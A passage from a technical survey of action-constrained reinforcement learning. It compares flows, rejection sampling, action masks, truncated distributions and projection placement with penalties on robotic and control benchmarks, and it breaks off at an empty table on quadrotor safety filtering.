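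They apply the map outside the policy, between the learning algorithm and a trajectory planner. Because the map never sends two raw actions to the same feasible action, it creates no flat region in a critic trained on raw actions. On a simulated table-tennis robot, their method learned faster and performed better than earlier combinations of reinforcement learning and planning.

Both of the benchmark's maps also add computing time. With SAC, Kasaura and colleagues measured an overhead of 140–150%, which would lengthen an hour of training with the constraint in the environment and a penalty to almost two and a half hours.

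## 2023 to 2025: Policies that generate or sample only feasible actions

Projection, α-projection and radial squashing are fixed formulas that correct whatever the actor proposes. From 2023 on, several groups built policies whose actions are mostly or always feasible before any solver runs. Some trained a network to map raw actions into the feasible set, some drew actions until one satisfied the constraints, and others reshaped the policy's range or its probability distribution. If such a policy can still produce infeasible actions, the constraint is hard only if another mechanism keeps those actions from being executed.

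### A learned map into the feasible set

A normalizing flow is a neural network that is invertible by construction. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2023), in *FlowPG*, train one to turn the box of raw actions $[-1,1]^m$ into the feasible set of the current state. The flow has six layers. Each leaves some components unchanged and shifts and scales the others:

$$a_{1:d} = u_{1:d}, \qquad a_{d+1:m} = \big(u_{d+1:m} - t(u_{1:d},s)\big)\odot e^{-k(u_{1:d},s)}$$

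The functions $t$ and $k$ are ordinary networks that also take the state as input, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. For the two motors with $a_1+a_2\le1$ and commands between −2 and 2, a first command of 0.8 requires the second to lie between −2 and 0.2. A layer that has learned $a_2 = 1.1\,u_2 - 0.9$ covers exactly that range.

Because the scale factors are never zero, the method avoids the zero-gradient problem. Every component of the critic's gradient reaches the actor, although it can become small.

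The flow learns from examples of feasible actions, which can be hard to find. Random torques rarely satisfy Reacher's circular limit, so Brahmanage and colleagues simulate a particle that bounces inside the feasible set. This produces a million examples in at most five minutes. For bike sharing, they compile the limits into a decision diagram that represents all 23,751 valid allocations.

After training each flow, they fed 100,000 random raw actions through it to see how many came out infeasible. They also measured how much of the feasible set the flow can reach. The last column of the table comes from *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a later study by the same researchers, and shows how often FlowPG's policy produced an infeasible action during training.

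| Task | Random raw actions mapped outside the set | Share of the set within reach | Training steps with an infeasible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, circle | 0.02% | 97.9% | 0.03% |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 | 2.8% | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Hopper, driving power 10 | 12.1% | 81.6% | 4.9% |
| Walker2d, driving power 10 | 13.4% | 83.6% | 16.4% |
| Bike sharing | 14.4% | 82.4% | – |

On HalfCheetah, a flow that looked 97% accurate produced infeasible actions on most training steps. Exploration noise is probably not the main cause, because the trained policies still produced infeasible actions on 61% of test steps. A more likely explanation is that training pushes the policy towards the edge of the feasible set, where small errors in the flow matter most. The robot may also reach states that were rare in the flow's training data.

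A projection corrects every infeasible action the flow generates before it is executed, so the solver, not the flow, enforces the hard limit. The flow also cannot produce 22% of the feasible actions on HalfCheetah (second column), and if the best action is among them, the policy can only get close to it.

FlowPG builds on DDPG and puts the constraint in the policy. The buffer stores executed actions, and the actor's gradient passes through the flow, whose weights stay fixed. However, neither the gradient nor the next action in the critic's target passes through the final projection. When the flow outputs an infeasible action, the critic therefore evaluates that infeasible action, as in the mixed placement. Brahmanage and colleagues defend this by showing that these actions are close to the feasible set, with most in bike sharing off by less than one bike.

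Over ten seeds, FlowPG's returns matched NFWPO's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and exceeded them on Reacher and bike sharing. It trained two to three times as fast because NFWPO has to solve optimisation problems for every actor update. The flow must first be trained, which takes between ten minutes and two hours. DDPG with an ordinary projection ran even faster than FlowPG but had lower returns.

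### Training the flow from violations

The later study removes the need for examples. It trains the flow on the size of the violation, $\mathrm{CV}(a,s)$, which adds up the amounts by which an action exceeds each limit. The flow $f$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,u}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}\big(f(u,s),s\big) - \log\Big|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\Big|\Big], \qquad \lambda = 1000$$

where $u$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The first term pulls outputs into the feasible set. The second rewards the flow for stretching volume, so the outputs spread out until they fill the set evenly. This method, CV-Flows, needs only a formula for the limits and a plausible range of states.

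In the SAC version, the buffer stores raw actions and the critic trains on them. The flow and the projection behind it belong to the system's response, so the constraint is in the environment, and no gradient has to pass through the flow. To reward variety among executed actions and not raw ones, SAC needs the executed action's log-density, which includes the flow's determinant. Since a well-trained flow turns the normal distribution into a uniform one over the feasible set, the determinant drops out:

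$$\log\pi(a\mid s)\approx\log\mu(u\mid s)+\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2+K(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of raw actions, and $K(s)$ does not depend on the action. Averaged over raw actions drawn from $\mu$, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\mu$ and the standard normal distribution. SAC's entropy bonus therefore pulls the policy towards the raw actions on which the flow was trained. Without the squared term, the agents struggled to learn on every task, and violations rose on nearly all of them.

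With this term, SAC's raw output was infeasible on 5% of HalfCheetah's training steps, compared with 61% for FlowPG. Returns were comparable to those of TD3 and SAC with the constraint in the environment and a penalty. For a DDPG version that stores executed actions and sends the gradient through the flow, the raw output was still infeasible on 35% of HalfCheetah's steps. Its return was lower than the SAC version's on HalfCheetah (8,171 against 9,181) but higher on Walker2d under the driving-power cap (4,263 against 3,733). Since the two versions differ in both algorithm and placement, these results don't isolate the effect of either.

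The method's advantage is clearest on non-convex sets, where projection is slow. One test confined Reacher's torques to a thin ring, $0.04\le a_1^2+a_2^2\le0.05$. CV-Flows produced actions outside the ring on 0.01% of training steps and ran at least ten times as fast as the projection-based methods. However, a continuous invertible map cannot turn a disc into a full ring, so the flow must leave a gap somewhere, and the violation rate does not measure the size of that gap.

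The study also tried the ball and spaceship tasks of Dalal and colleagues, where the limits apply to the state and a learned linear model translates them into limits on the action. Here the projection inherits the model's errors. Even after correction, the spaceship broke its limits in 11% to 12% of training episodes, so the constraint was no longer hard. (Dalal and colleagues reported no violations, but they counted evaluation episodes.)

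### Accepting and rejecting proposals

ARAM, a method by Hung and colleagues, uses neither a solver nor a generative model. It draws actions from an ordinary SAC policy until one satisfies the constraints, and the robot executes that action. The constraints don't need to be convex or differentiable. But if a fraction $p$ of draws is feasible, finding an action takes $1/p$ draws on average, and $p$ may be close to zero for an untrained policy.

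ARAM therefore teaches the policy to propose feasible actions. It treats each rejection as a step of the decision problem in which the state stays the same, the reward is zero and the agent pays a penalty $\mathcal K$. Suppose the knee's cap is 0.6 and the policy draws 0.9, then 0.55. The algorithm stores two transitions:

$$(s,\ 0.9,\ \text{reward } 0,\ \text{penalty } {-\mathcal K},\ s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (s,\ 0.55,\ \text{reward } r,\ \text{penalty } 0,\ s')$$

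The motor never receives 0.9, so the robot gathers experience of infeasible actions at no risk.

The extra steps do not change which policy is best. A deterministic policy that proposes an infeasible action in some state would repeat it forever, for a total penalty of $\mathcal K/(1-\gamma)$. Any feasible action is better because it delays that penalty by at least one step. The proof requires nonnegative rewards, so the designer must first shift any reward that can be negative, such as minus a robot's distance from a target. Without the shift, the robot could gain from standing still.

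Rejected proposals go into a separate buffer. At the start, 20% of each training batch comes from this buffer, and the share is multiplied by 0.9 every 10,000 steps, reaching about 7% after 100,000. The critic estimates future reward and future penalties separately. Hung and colleagues train one policy for all relative weights of reward and penalties, with the weights as an input, and test it with 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on penalties. Policies trained with a single fixed weight did not achieve both high returns and few violations.

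The acceptance rate rises because the critic learns to assign lower values to proposals beyond the limit. But the penalty is the same for a torque of 0.65 as for 0.95, so an exact critic is still flat beyond the limit. The slope that moves the actor back must come from the network's smoothing of the drop at the limit, or from other states. This slope may be weak for proposals far beyond the limit. A penalty that grows with the distance would avoid this problem.

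ARAM used 100 to 100,000 times fewer projections in training than most of the methods compared. On the data-network task, 94% of its proposed actions were feasible, against 4% for SAC with the constraint in the environment and a penalty. ARAM also worked with 20 packet flows sharing 30 links. It ran a million test steps on HalfCheetah in 57 seconds, about a quarter of the time SAC with projection took. Hung and colleagues keep a projection as a backup in tests.

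The experiments also included FOCOPS, a method for limits on average cost, with a projection added. ARAM achieved higher reward on all eight tasks, for example 8,380 against 6,080 on HalfCheetah. Evidently, adding a projection to make actions safe is not enough to make a method designed for average limits competitive.

### Continuous action masking

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) takes the rescaling that Krasowski and colleagues had used for boxes and extends it to other convex sets. It proposes three masks and tests them with PPO, whose critic takes only a state as input and estimates its value.

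The ray mask shrinks the whole action range towards the centre $c$ of the feasible set:

$$a = c+\frac{\lambda_C(u)}{\lambda_A(u)}\,(u-c)$$

Here $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_A$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $u$, to the edge of the feasible set and to the edge of the full range. For the two motors with $c=(0,0)$, the line from $c$ through the raw action (1.2, 0.6) meets the edge of the feasible set at (0.67, 0.33) and the edge of the full range at (2, 1). The feasible edge is a third as far from $c$, so the motors execute (0.4, 0.2). The slope of the map is one third everywhere along this line, whereas the slope of radial squashing shrinks with distance from $c$.

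With PPO, the gradient is the same whether the ray mask is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. The two log-densities differ only by the log-determinant of the map's Jacobian, which for a recorded action does not depend on the policy's parameters. This argument doesn't cover TD3 and SAC, which train the actor using the critic's gradient, and Stolz and colleagues leave those algorithms to future work.

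The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are sets of the form

$$\{c+G\beta:\ -1\le\beta_i\le1\}$$

Each column of $G$ is a direction the action can move in. A planar drone with two thrusters might have one column that raises both thrusts and another that raises the first while lowering the second. The policy chooses the coefficients $\beta$, and one matrix multiplication gives the action. If there are more columns than actuators, several choices of $\beta$ give the same action, so action aliasing occurs again.

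The distributional mask keeps the policy's normal distribution but cuts off everything outside the feasible set. It samples from the rest with a random walk called hit-and-run, which repeatedly picks a random direction and draws a new point from the feasible part of the line through the current point in that direction. Stolz and colleagues use $m^3$ steps for $m$ actuators, or 216 for a walker with six joints.

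The table shows average returns in tests after ten training runs. In the first task, Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle.

| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random feasible replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
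| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | – |
| Feasible share of the action range | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |

PPO alone is a weak baseline on Walker2d because each violation ended the episode. Without that rule, PPO scored 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions satisfied the limit. Random replacement is the fairer comparison because it also executes only feasible actions. The masks clearly beat random replacement on Seeker and Walker2d and roughly tied with it on the drones. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking has the advantage when the feasible set is not too small. The masks' win on Walker2d, where the set is smallest, does not fit that pattern.

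Training on Walker2d took 0.35 hours with PPO alone, 0.56 hours with the generator mask and 0.96 hours with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 60 hours, so it was left out.

Two later papers extend the ray mask. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises it to non-convex sets in which every straight line from the centre to the boundary stays inside the set. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) applies ray scaling to large robot policies that build up an action over several steps, and corrects the action after each step. *CAMEL* (2025) applies interval masking to TD3, but a language model supplies the bounds and the algorithm randomly drops them during training, so they guide the policy without imposing a hard limit.

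### Truncated distributions

The distributional mask had a second weakness besides its speed. Its policy has the density

$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int_{C(s)}\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\,d\tilde a$$

inside the feasible set and zero outside. The constant $Z$ is the probability that an ordinary draw is feasible, and it changes with the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues ignored that change in the gradient.

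For the knee, omitting the correction can reverse the sign of an update. Suppose the mean torque is 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1, the cap is 0.6, and a draw of 0.55 turned out well. Without the correction, the score for the mean is $(0.55-0.6)/0.1^2=-5$, so the update lowers the mean. But the torques that remain after truncation average 0.52, so the draw was above average and the mean should rise. The derivative of $\log Z$ is about −8, and subtracting it gives the correct score of about +3.

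When each motor has its own fixed range, $Z$ is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, and the entropy also has a closed form. When a limit couples several motors, computing $Z$, the entropy and the mean of the truncated distribution requires integrating over an irregular region. Numerical integration is slow in high dimensions and makes it hard to pass a gradient back to the policy.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, replace the feasible set with boxes. They compute the largest box that fits inside it and the smallest box that contains it, for which the formulas are exact. The true $Z$ lies between the two values. Their combined estimate in $m$ dimensions is

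$$Z\approx\Big(1-\frac1{2^m}\Big)Z_{\text{inner}}+\frac1{2^m}Z_{\text{outer}}$$

and they estimate the entropy the same way. For the two motors, with both means at 0.3 and both standard deviations at 0.3, the inner box gives 0.56, the outer box 1.00 and the combination 0.67. The true value is 0.83. The outer box here is the whole action range, so its $Z$ hardly changes with the mean and supplies almost no correction to the gradient.

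They avoid computing the mean. In tests they execute the most probable feasible action, which is a projection that weights each motor by the inverse of its variance. If the means are 1.2 and 0.6 and the standard deviations 0.3 and 0.1, the first motor takes nine tenths of the correction, and the result is (0.48, 0.52). For non-convex sets they propose a union of boxes but did not test it. (Their printed formula for its entropy leaves out the weights on the individual boxes' entropies.)

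To draw an action, they make up to 100 ordinary draws and switch to hit-and-run if none is feasible. They criticise ARAM for having no such limit on its sampling time. SAC also needs the action to be a differentiable function of the policy's mean $m$ and spread. They therefore shift and rescale the feasible set, draw noise $\tilde\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution truncated to the rescaled set, and compute $a=m+L\tilde\epsilon$, where $L$ contains the spread. The critic's gradient can then pass back to $m$ and $L$. The constraint is applied in the policy, so the critic trains only on feasible actions.

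The gradient calculation treats the noise as fixed, although the noise's permitted range depends on the mean. When the knee's mean is at the cap, raising it by 0.01 raises the average executed torque by less than 0.004, but the gradient is calculated as if the increase were the full 0.01. This error does not occur with fixed ranges because a different sampling formula includes the limits.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff trained PPO and SAC ten times on two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker with several obstacles and on the flat drone. Both algorithms failed on Seeker when they used densities from the original distribution. They learned it best when $Z$ was estimated with the outer box, although this estimate was the least accurate in separate tests in more than two dimensions. The researchers suspect that very small values of $Z$ make the other estimates unstable. On the drone, SAC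 again did better with corrected densities, but PPO with the coupled limits did slightly better without them. The correction usually helped, but the experiments did not compare the method with projections, flows or masks.

### Comparisons on the same tasks

Only ARAM and the flows share tasks and limits with the benchmark of Kasaura and colleagues. Even bike sharing differs, because Hung and colleagues give each station 40 places instead of 35 and allow the total to be off by five. The table shows the percentage of infeasible actions before correction for three matching robot tasks. The rows marked "steps" come from the CV-Flows study, which ran the finished policy for 100 episodes. The rows marked "draws" come from the feasibility counts by Hung and colleagues. TD3 and SAC both had a penalty and the constraint in the environment.

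| Task | TD3 | SAC | NFWPO | FlowPG | CV-Flows with SAC | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, circle (steps) | 55 | 14 | 22 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Reacher, circle (draws) | 75 | 7 | 3 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Hopper, driving power 10 (steps) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 0.4 | – |
| Hopper, driving power 10 (draws) | 3 | 60 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 (steps) | 72 | 43 | 10 | 61 | 5 | – |
| HalfCheetah, power 20 (draws) | 65 | 22 | 3 | 22 | – | 22 |

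The two studies' results for the same algorithms differ too much to rank ARAM against CV-Flows. For SAC on Hopper, one reported 5% infeasible actions and the other 60%. Final returns do not show which method is better either. On HalfCheetah, CV-Flows with SAC reached 9,181 and ARAM 8,380, and on Hopper they reached 2,935 and 3,070, with overlapping spreads. In Hung and colleagues' timings on HalfCheetah, FlowPG took 211 seconds per million test steps, about as long as TD3 with projection.

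### Feasible sets that change with the state

All four approaches can handle limits that depend on the state, but the work each new state requires differs.

| Method | Work in each new state | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| FlowPG and CV-Flows | one pass through the flow | the flow's training covered similar states |
| ARAM | one check of the limits per draw | enough draws are feasible |
| Ray mask | finding the centre and a boundary point | straight lines from the centre stay inside the set |
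| Generator mask | one matrix multiplication | the set is a zonotope with a fixed number of columns |
| Truncated distribution | computing the boxes, then sampling | the set is convex, for the tested version |

The masks and the truncated distributions also require an explicit description of the feasible set, which can be slow to compute. For the drones, Stolz and colleagues solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the largest zonotope of safe actions, and this computation accounts for most of the extra training time in their experiments. A simpler description is not always available. When they tried to describe the flat drone's safe thrusts with a separate range for each thruster, the problem often had no solution.

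## 2025 to 2026: Constraint in the environment or in the policy, and what penalties repair

Kasaura and colleagues' benchmark showed that TD3 and SAC with the constraint in the environment keep up with algorithms designed for action constraints, but it did not explain why. In March 2026, Markgraf and colleagues used proofs and experiments to compare this placement with putting the constraint in the policy. Both versions used the same projection onto the same convex feasible set, so the executed actions were equally safe.

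### The best possible return is the same

The paper's first theorem is that the optimal value is the same whether the constraint is in the environment or in the policy. For any policy that proposes a raw action $u$, the system executes $P_s(u)$ whether the environment applies the projection or the policy applies it as its last layer. The states and rewards then follow the same distribution, so the returns are equal.

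Conversely, a policy that outputs only feasible actions can run in the protected environment, where the projection leaves its actions unchanged. Any return achievable in one placement is therefore achievable in the other, so the best returns are equal.

Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters requires the largest invariant set, because it compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy of the original system. Markgraf and colleagues don't need that assumption, because if an overly cautious filter lowers the best return, it does so equally whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy.

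The theorem does not prove that an algorithm will find the optimum. Markgraf and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms rarely find it when states and actions are continuous, so the updates matter more in practice.

### Identical updates for A2C

The updates can also be identical. A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) is an on-policy algorithm with a random policy and a critic $V(s)$ that takes only the state as input. It judges an action by how much better things went afterwards than the critic predicted:

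$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The actor then follows $\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t\mid s_t)$.

The advantage estimate contains states and rewards but no actions, so it is the same whether the algorithm records $u$ or $P_s(u)$. The logarithm does contain an action, but Gros and colleagues had shown that the density of the raw sample gives the correct gradient for a projected policy, so this factor is the same too. If both versions start with the same weights and draw the same random numbers, their networks remain identical after every update.

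This result depends on using the raw density in both versions. Fujita and Maeda's modified score, which treats the clipped action as the policy's output, gives the same gradient only on average.

### Why an imperfect critic can help

TD3's critic does take an action as input, so the two placements lead to different updates. Both suffer from action aliasing. For a boundary point $b$ of a convex feasible set, the raw actions that project to $b$ are those of the form $b+\zeta n$, where $\zeta>0$ and $n$ belongs to the normal cone:

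$$N(b) = \{\,n : n^\top(a-b)\le 0 \ \text{ for every feasible } a\,\}$$

If the constraint is in the environment, an exact critic is flat across these raw actions because it assigns them all the same value as $b$. If the constraint is in the policy, the projection's derivative removes the same part of the slope. Markgraf and colleagues consider the second effect more harmful because it occurs at every update, even if the critic is inexact.

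The two motors with the limit $a_1+a_2\le1$ and the best action (0.3, 0.3) illustrate the difference. For equal raw commands $(t,t)$, the true value is $-2(t-0.3)^2$ up to $t=0.5$ and −0.08 beyond it. Suppose the network blurs this curve and returns the average over the range from $t-0.2$ to $t+0.2$. At $t=0.6$, its slope is

$$\frac{-0.08-(-0.02)}{0.4} = -0.15$$

so the update lowers both commands, and the raw action drifts back into the feasible set.

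With a projection layer, no critic error can have this effect. If the critic estimates the slope at (0.5, 0.5) as (−0.5, −0.2) instead of the correct (−0.4, −0.4), the layer's derivative turns that estimate into (−0.15, 0.15), so the sum of the raw commands still does not change.

Blurring helps only near the boundary, however. At $t=0.9$, the blurred critic is as flat as the exact one.

### Three penalties

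All three penalties use the squared size of the correction, with an adjustable weight $w$:

$$h(s,u) = w\,\lVert u-P_s(u)\rVert^2$$

A reward penalty replaces the reward $r$ with $r-h$. Since returns are sums, the critic then estimates $Q(s,u)-Q^{\text{pen}}(s,u)$, where $Q^{\text{pen}}$ is the expected discounted sum of present and future corrections:

$$Q^{\text{pen}}(s,u)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^\infty\gamma^k h(s_k,u_k)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ u_0=u\Big]$$

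With the constraint in the policy, a reward penalty cannot replace the part of the slope that the projection's derivative removes.

The usual remedy in the policy is therefore the actor-loss penalty that Chen and colleagues used for buildings and solar inverters. It takes no account of later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic instead. This is a second network that takes the raw action as input and learns $Q^{\text{pen}}$ from the target

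$$y^{\text{pen}} = w\,\lVert u-P_s(u)\rVert^2+\gamma\,Q'^{\,\text{pen}}(s',u')$$

Here is what the actor maximises in each case:

| Penalty | Placement | Actor's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | environment | $Q(s,u)-Q^{\text{pen}}(s,u)$, estimated by one critic |
| Actor-loss penalty | policy | $Q(s,P_s(u))-h(s,u)$ |
| Penalty critic | policy | $Q(s,P_s(u))-Q^{\text{pen}}(s,u)$, estimated by two critics |

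The gradient of $Q^{\text{pen}}$ reaches the actor without passing through the projection, so the penalty critic can supply the component that the projection removes from the first term.

### Stopping at the boundary

As the two-motor example showed, the actor-loss penalty's inward push fades to zero at the boundary, so with small steps the raw action never crosses it.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a single state, where the actions did continue into the interior with a reward penalty or a penalty critic. They present this as an advantage of the two methods that use a critic.

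In a one-step problem with exact critics, however, this advantage disappears. There are no later corrections, so $Q^{\text{pen}}(s,u)$ is just $h(s,u)$. The value of a raw action in the environment is the reward of its projection, $r(P_s(u))$. All three objectives in the table then become

$$r(P_s(u)) - w\,\lVert u-P_s(u)\rVert^2$$

They have the same gradient, and all three methods stop at the boundary.

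Future corrections do not change this outside the feasible set. They depend on the next state, which depends on the executed action, so an exact penalty critic's estimate of them is also the same for every raw action in the cone. That estimate can move the executed action along the boundary, or make it avoid states where corrections are common, but it cannot push the raw action across the boundary.

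The penalty critic is useful partly because its error can push the raw action across the boundary into the set. The true penalty is $wd^2$ at distance $d$ outside the set and zero inside. If a network smooths this curve over 0.2 on each side of the boundary, the slope there is $0.04w/0.4=0.1w$ instead of zero, and the raw action keeps moving inwards. This is the most likely reason the actions in the illustration reached the interior, since its critics were neural networks.

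### TD3 on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks:

- A pendulum with one actuator has to stay upright.
- A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has to hold its position with two thrusts, despite random disturbances.
- In the seeker task, a point with two controllable accelerations has to reach a goal. One of three obstacles is always in the way. (The printed reward formula lacks a minus sign and would reward distance from the goal.)
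- In the energy task, a controller operates a building's battery and heat pump to keep the room near a set temperature at low cost. The state of charge and temperatures have hard limits.

The safe states for the pendulum and the quadrotor form an invariant set around the target position, so acting well and acting safely mostly coincide. In the seeker task they conflict, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles.

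They trained each version seven times and tested each trained policy with ten random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings once, without a safeguard, and tried four penalty weights: 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows TD3's average return, using the best weight for each penalty. The last column gives the training time with the constraint in the policy divided by the training time with it in the environment.

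| Task | Env. | Env., reward penalty | Policy | Policy, actor-loss penalty | Policy, penalty critic | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 5.5–6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 9.0–12.0 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6–3.7 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3–12.5 |

Without penalties, applying the constraint in the environment worked much better than applying it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Much of the gap came from several runs with the constraint in the policy that failed to converge.

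Both penalties in the policy improved the average return on all four tasks. On the quadrotor, the penalty critic raised the return from −66.3 to −44.3, compared with −42.8 for the reward penalty in the environment. The standard deviations are above 10, so these two results are effectively tied. In the statistical tests, at least one of the penalised policy versions always matched or outperformed the environment version with a reward penalty.

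Each penalised version was tested with four weights, and choosing the best weight by the test results favours these versions. On the quadrotor, though, the largest weight gave the best result for all three penalties, so a larger one might have done better.

The reward penalty lowered returns on the pendulum and energy tasks at every weight. On the pendulum, the returns were −13.2, −29.3, −23.3 and −45.5 as the weight increased, compared with −11.5 without a penalty. On the energy task, they ranged from −18.7 to −23.1, compared with −16.1 without a penalty.

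This harm is surprising, because a penalty on the correction does not lower the best achievable return of a deterministic policy. The policy can propose the projected action directly, which has the same effect on the system and incurs no penalty. The reward penalty must therefore have made learning harder. This is clearest on the pendulum, where policies trained without a penalty needed almost no corrections, so a penalty had almost nothing to fix.

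One possible cause is the smoothing noise in TD3's target, which can push a feasible next action over the limit and so add a penalty to the target. The critic may therefore undervalue states near the edge of the safe region. Another possible cause is that one network has to estimate both the task's rewards and the penalties, and the penalties can be far larger than the rewards early in training.

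The penalty critic in the policy did not have this problem, but the experiment can't show whether the placement or the separate network was the reason. Telling them apart would require testing a separate penalty critic with the constraint in the environment, which Markgraf and colleagues did not do.

### Corrections and returns

The number of corrected actions per test episode, for the same settings, gives a different picture.

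| Task | Env. | Env., reward penalty | Policy | Policy, actor-loss penalty | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0.03 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Quadrotor | 194 | 46 | 200 | 193 | 135 |
| Seeker | 84 | 80 | 82 | 44 | 43 |
| Energy | 17 | 3 | 23 | 16 | 12 |

On the quadrotor, with the constraint in the environment and no penalty, the agent needed nearly as many corrections as with the constraint in the policy, although its return was 17 points higher. An imperfect critic may have helped the agent find better executed actions, but it did not bring the raw actions back into the feasible set. Markgraf and colleagues see the results as support for their account of the flat critic. The support is indirect, because they compared returns and corrections but did not measure the slopes of the critics from these runs.

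The actor-loss penalty raised the quadrotor's return by 17 points, but the safeguard still corrected 193 actions per episode. This matches the theory, which predicts that raw actions approach the boundary from outside and so remain infeasible, however small the violation.

Fewer corrections did not always mean higher returns. In the energy task, reward penalties with weights of 1 and 2 eliminated all corrections but gave returns of −23.1 and −20.9. The penalty critic with a weight of 2 left 12 corrections per episode but gave a return of −12.6. If the safeguard remains in place after training, as it must under a hard constraint, a designer may prefer the controller trained with the penalty critic.

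Markgraf and colleagues suggest choosing between the two policy penalties based on where the best action lies. The penalty critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy task, where the best action is often inside the feasible set. The actor-loss penalty did better on the seeker task, where the best action is usually on the boundary and stopping there does no harm. Their suggestion fits the averages, but the differences are small compared with the spread between test episodes.

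### Computing time

Training took about 3.6 to 12.5 times as long with the constraint in the policy, depending on the projection problem. In the seeker task, the projection only has to check that an action lies in a given set. In the other tasks, it has to ensure that every state the system could reach next lies in the safe set, which is a larger problem. A reward penalty in the environment added no measurable time.

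Markgraf and colleagues expect faster optimisation layers to narrow the gap in training time. For now, a designer could complete several training runs with the constraint in the environment, perhaps with different penalty weights, in the time one run takes with the constraint in the policy.

Placing the constraint in the policy also requires a safeguard with a useful derivative, which a safeguard that switches to a backup controller lacks. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) therefore describes a workaround, treating the filter as part of the environment, but notes that this still leaves action aliasing. It instead proposes combining the learned and safe controllers more smoothly.

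### A2C and the missing SAC results

A2C gave identical returns whether the constraint was in the environment or in the policy, as the proof implies. Random policies can still suffer from action aliasing. On the pendulum, A2C without a penalty scored −177.1, and the safeguard corrected 170 actions per episode.

With a reward penalty, the pendulum result improved to −24.6 at the best weight but only to −156.4 at the worst. An actor-loss penalty on the policy's mean was far more reliable, scoring between −7.1 and −8.0 at all four weights. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty did better, scoring −50.3 compared with −58.6 for the actor-loss penalty.

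In the seeker task, A2C scored −19.5 without a penalty, which was its best result and better than every version of TD3. With a reward penalty of weight 2, A2C's score fell to −56.1 and corrections rose from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to balancing performance against safety, but that does not explain the additional corrections.

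The A2C results for the energy task are unreliable. The printed values for the actor-loss penalty are identical to TD3's. The columns for the reward penalty and the penalty critic also differ from each other, although the two methods should be equivalent for A2C.

Markgraf and colleagues did not test SAC, and they left SAC and PPO out of their theory because the derivations would have been too long. SAC has a stochastic policy like A2C, but its critic takes an action as input and its actor follows the critic's gradient, as in TD3, so the proof of identical updates does not apply to it. Both the flat critic and the loss of gradient through a projection can affect SAC. It also has the problem that projected actions have no ordinary density on the boundary.

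In the car tests by Oh and colleagues, SAC did well with the constraint in the environment and no correction penalty. Action aliasing was even stronger there than with projection, because the filter replaced all unsafe proposals in a given state with the same fallback action. But results for a car with two driven wheels may not carry over to robots with many joints.

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained SAC's critic on executed actions and penalised infeasible proposals in the actor's loss. Their filter uses a barrier function and a linear model learned from data, with a safety margin based on the model's errors on separate test data. On a cart that balances a pole, the method had no violations and matched or exceeded the returns of unconstrained SAC. On two simulated walking robots with speed limits, the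 margins were large and the filter often found no action that satisfied its condition. It then relaxed the condition, so it gave no guarantee on those steps. The study does not compare this design with SAC with the constraint in the environment.

### Flying a real quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested the environment placement on a real quadrotor, a small Crazyflie 2.0. They used PPO with a predictive safety filter and made three changes to training. The filter corrected every action while PPO learned from the raw one, the reward included a penalty of $\alpha\lVert u-a\rVert^2$ for each correction, and episodes started only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. (Here $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight.)

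In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits. Perfect tracking would have scored 250. Each policy in the table was trained five times, and the tests used 100 starting states.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
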